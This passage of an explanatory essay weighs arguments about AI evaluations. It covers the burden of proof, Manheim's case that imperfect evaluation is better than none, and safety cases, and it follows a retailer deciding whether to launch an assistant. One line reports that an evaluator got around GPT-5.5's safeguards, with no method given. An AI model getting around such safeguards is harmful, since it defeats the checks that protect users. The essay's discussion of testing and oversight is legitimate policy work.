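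The critics' deepest objection is about the burden of proof. If evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous, the company can release it whenever they fail, even if they had only a few days to test it. Since experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, the critics think companies should have to prove their work safe before continuing.

Defenders of evaluation answer that laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act, and that lawmakers can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. Evaluators have also prompted product changes, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found a way around them. That is good evidence that outsiders can get a specific fault fixed, but it doesn't show that they could stop a release.

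In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues more generally that imperfect evaluation is better than none. He accepts that scores are hard to interpret and that developers often disclose too little about how they obtained them. But policymakers who ignore evaluations have to rely on impressions, and people who did so have badly overestimated or underestimated AI's progress. In his view, even a bad evaluation provides some information, especially to a reader who understands what it measured.

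That condition matters because a reader who takes a 99% refusal rate as proof of safety may be worse off than one who has seen no score and so knows the question is open. Manheim also agrees with the critics that information has no value if it changes nobody's actions. His argument is strongest for the first few tests of something nobody has measured, and much weaker for the ten-thousandth test of the same kind.

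The two sides differ most over what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. A safety case partly answers the critics' objection, because the company has to argue that its system is safe, and a gap in the argument counts against release. This shifts the burden of proof only if somebody outside the company can reject the case. The retailer has 61% confidence that its assistant will meet the 1% target. No test has failed, so it will launch on Monday unless it has to justify launching. To do that, it would first have to find out what the assistant does with an order that has no delivery date.
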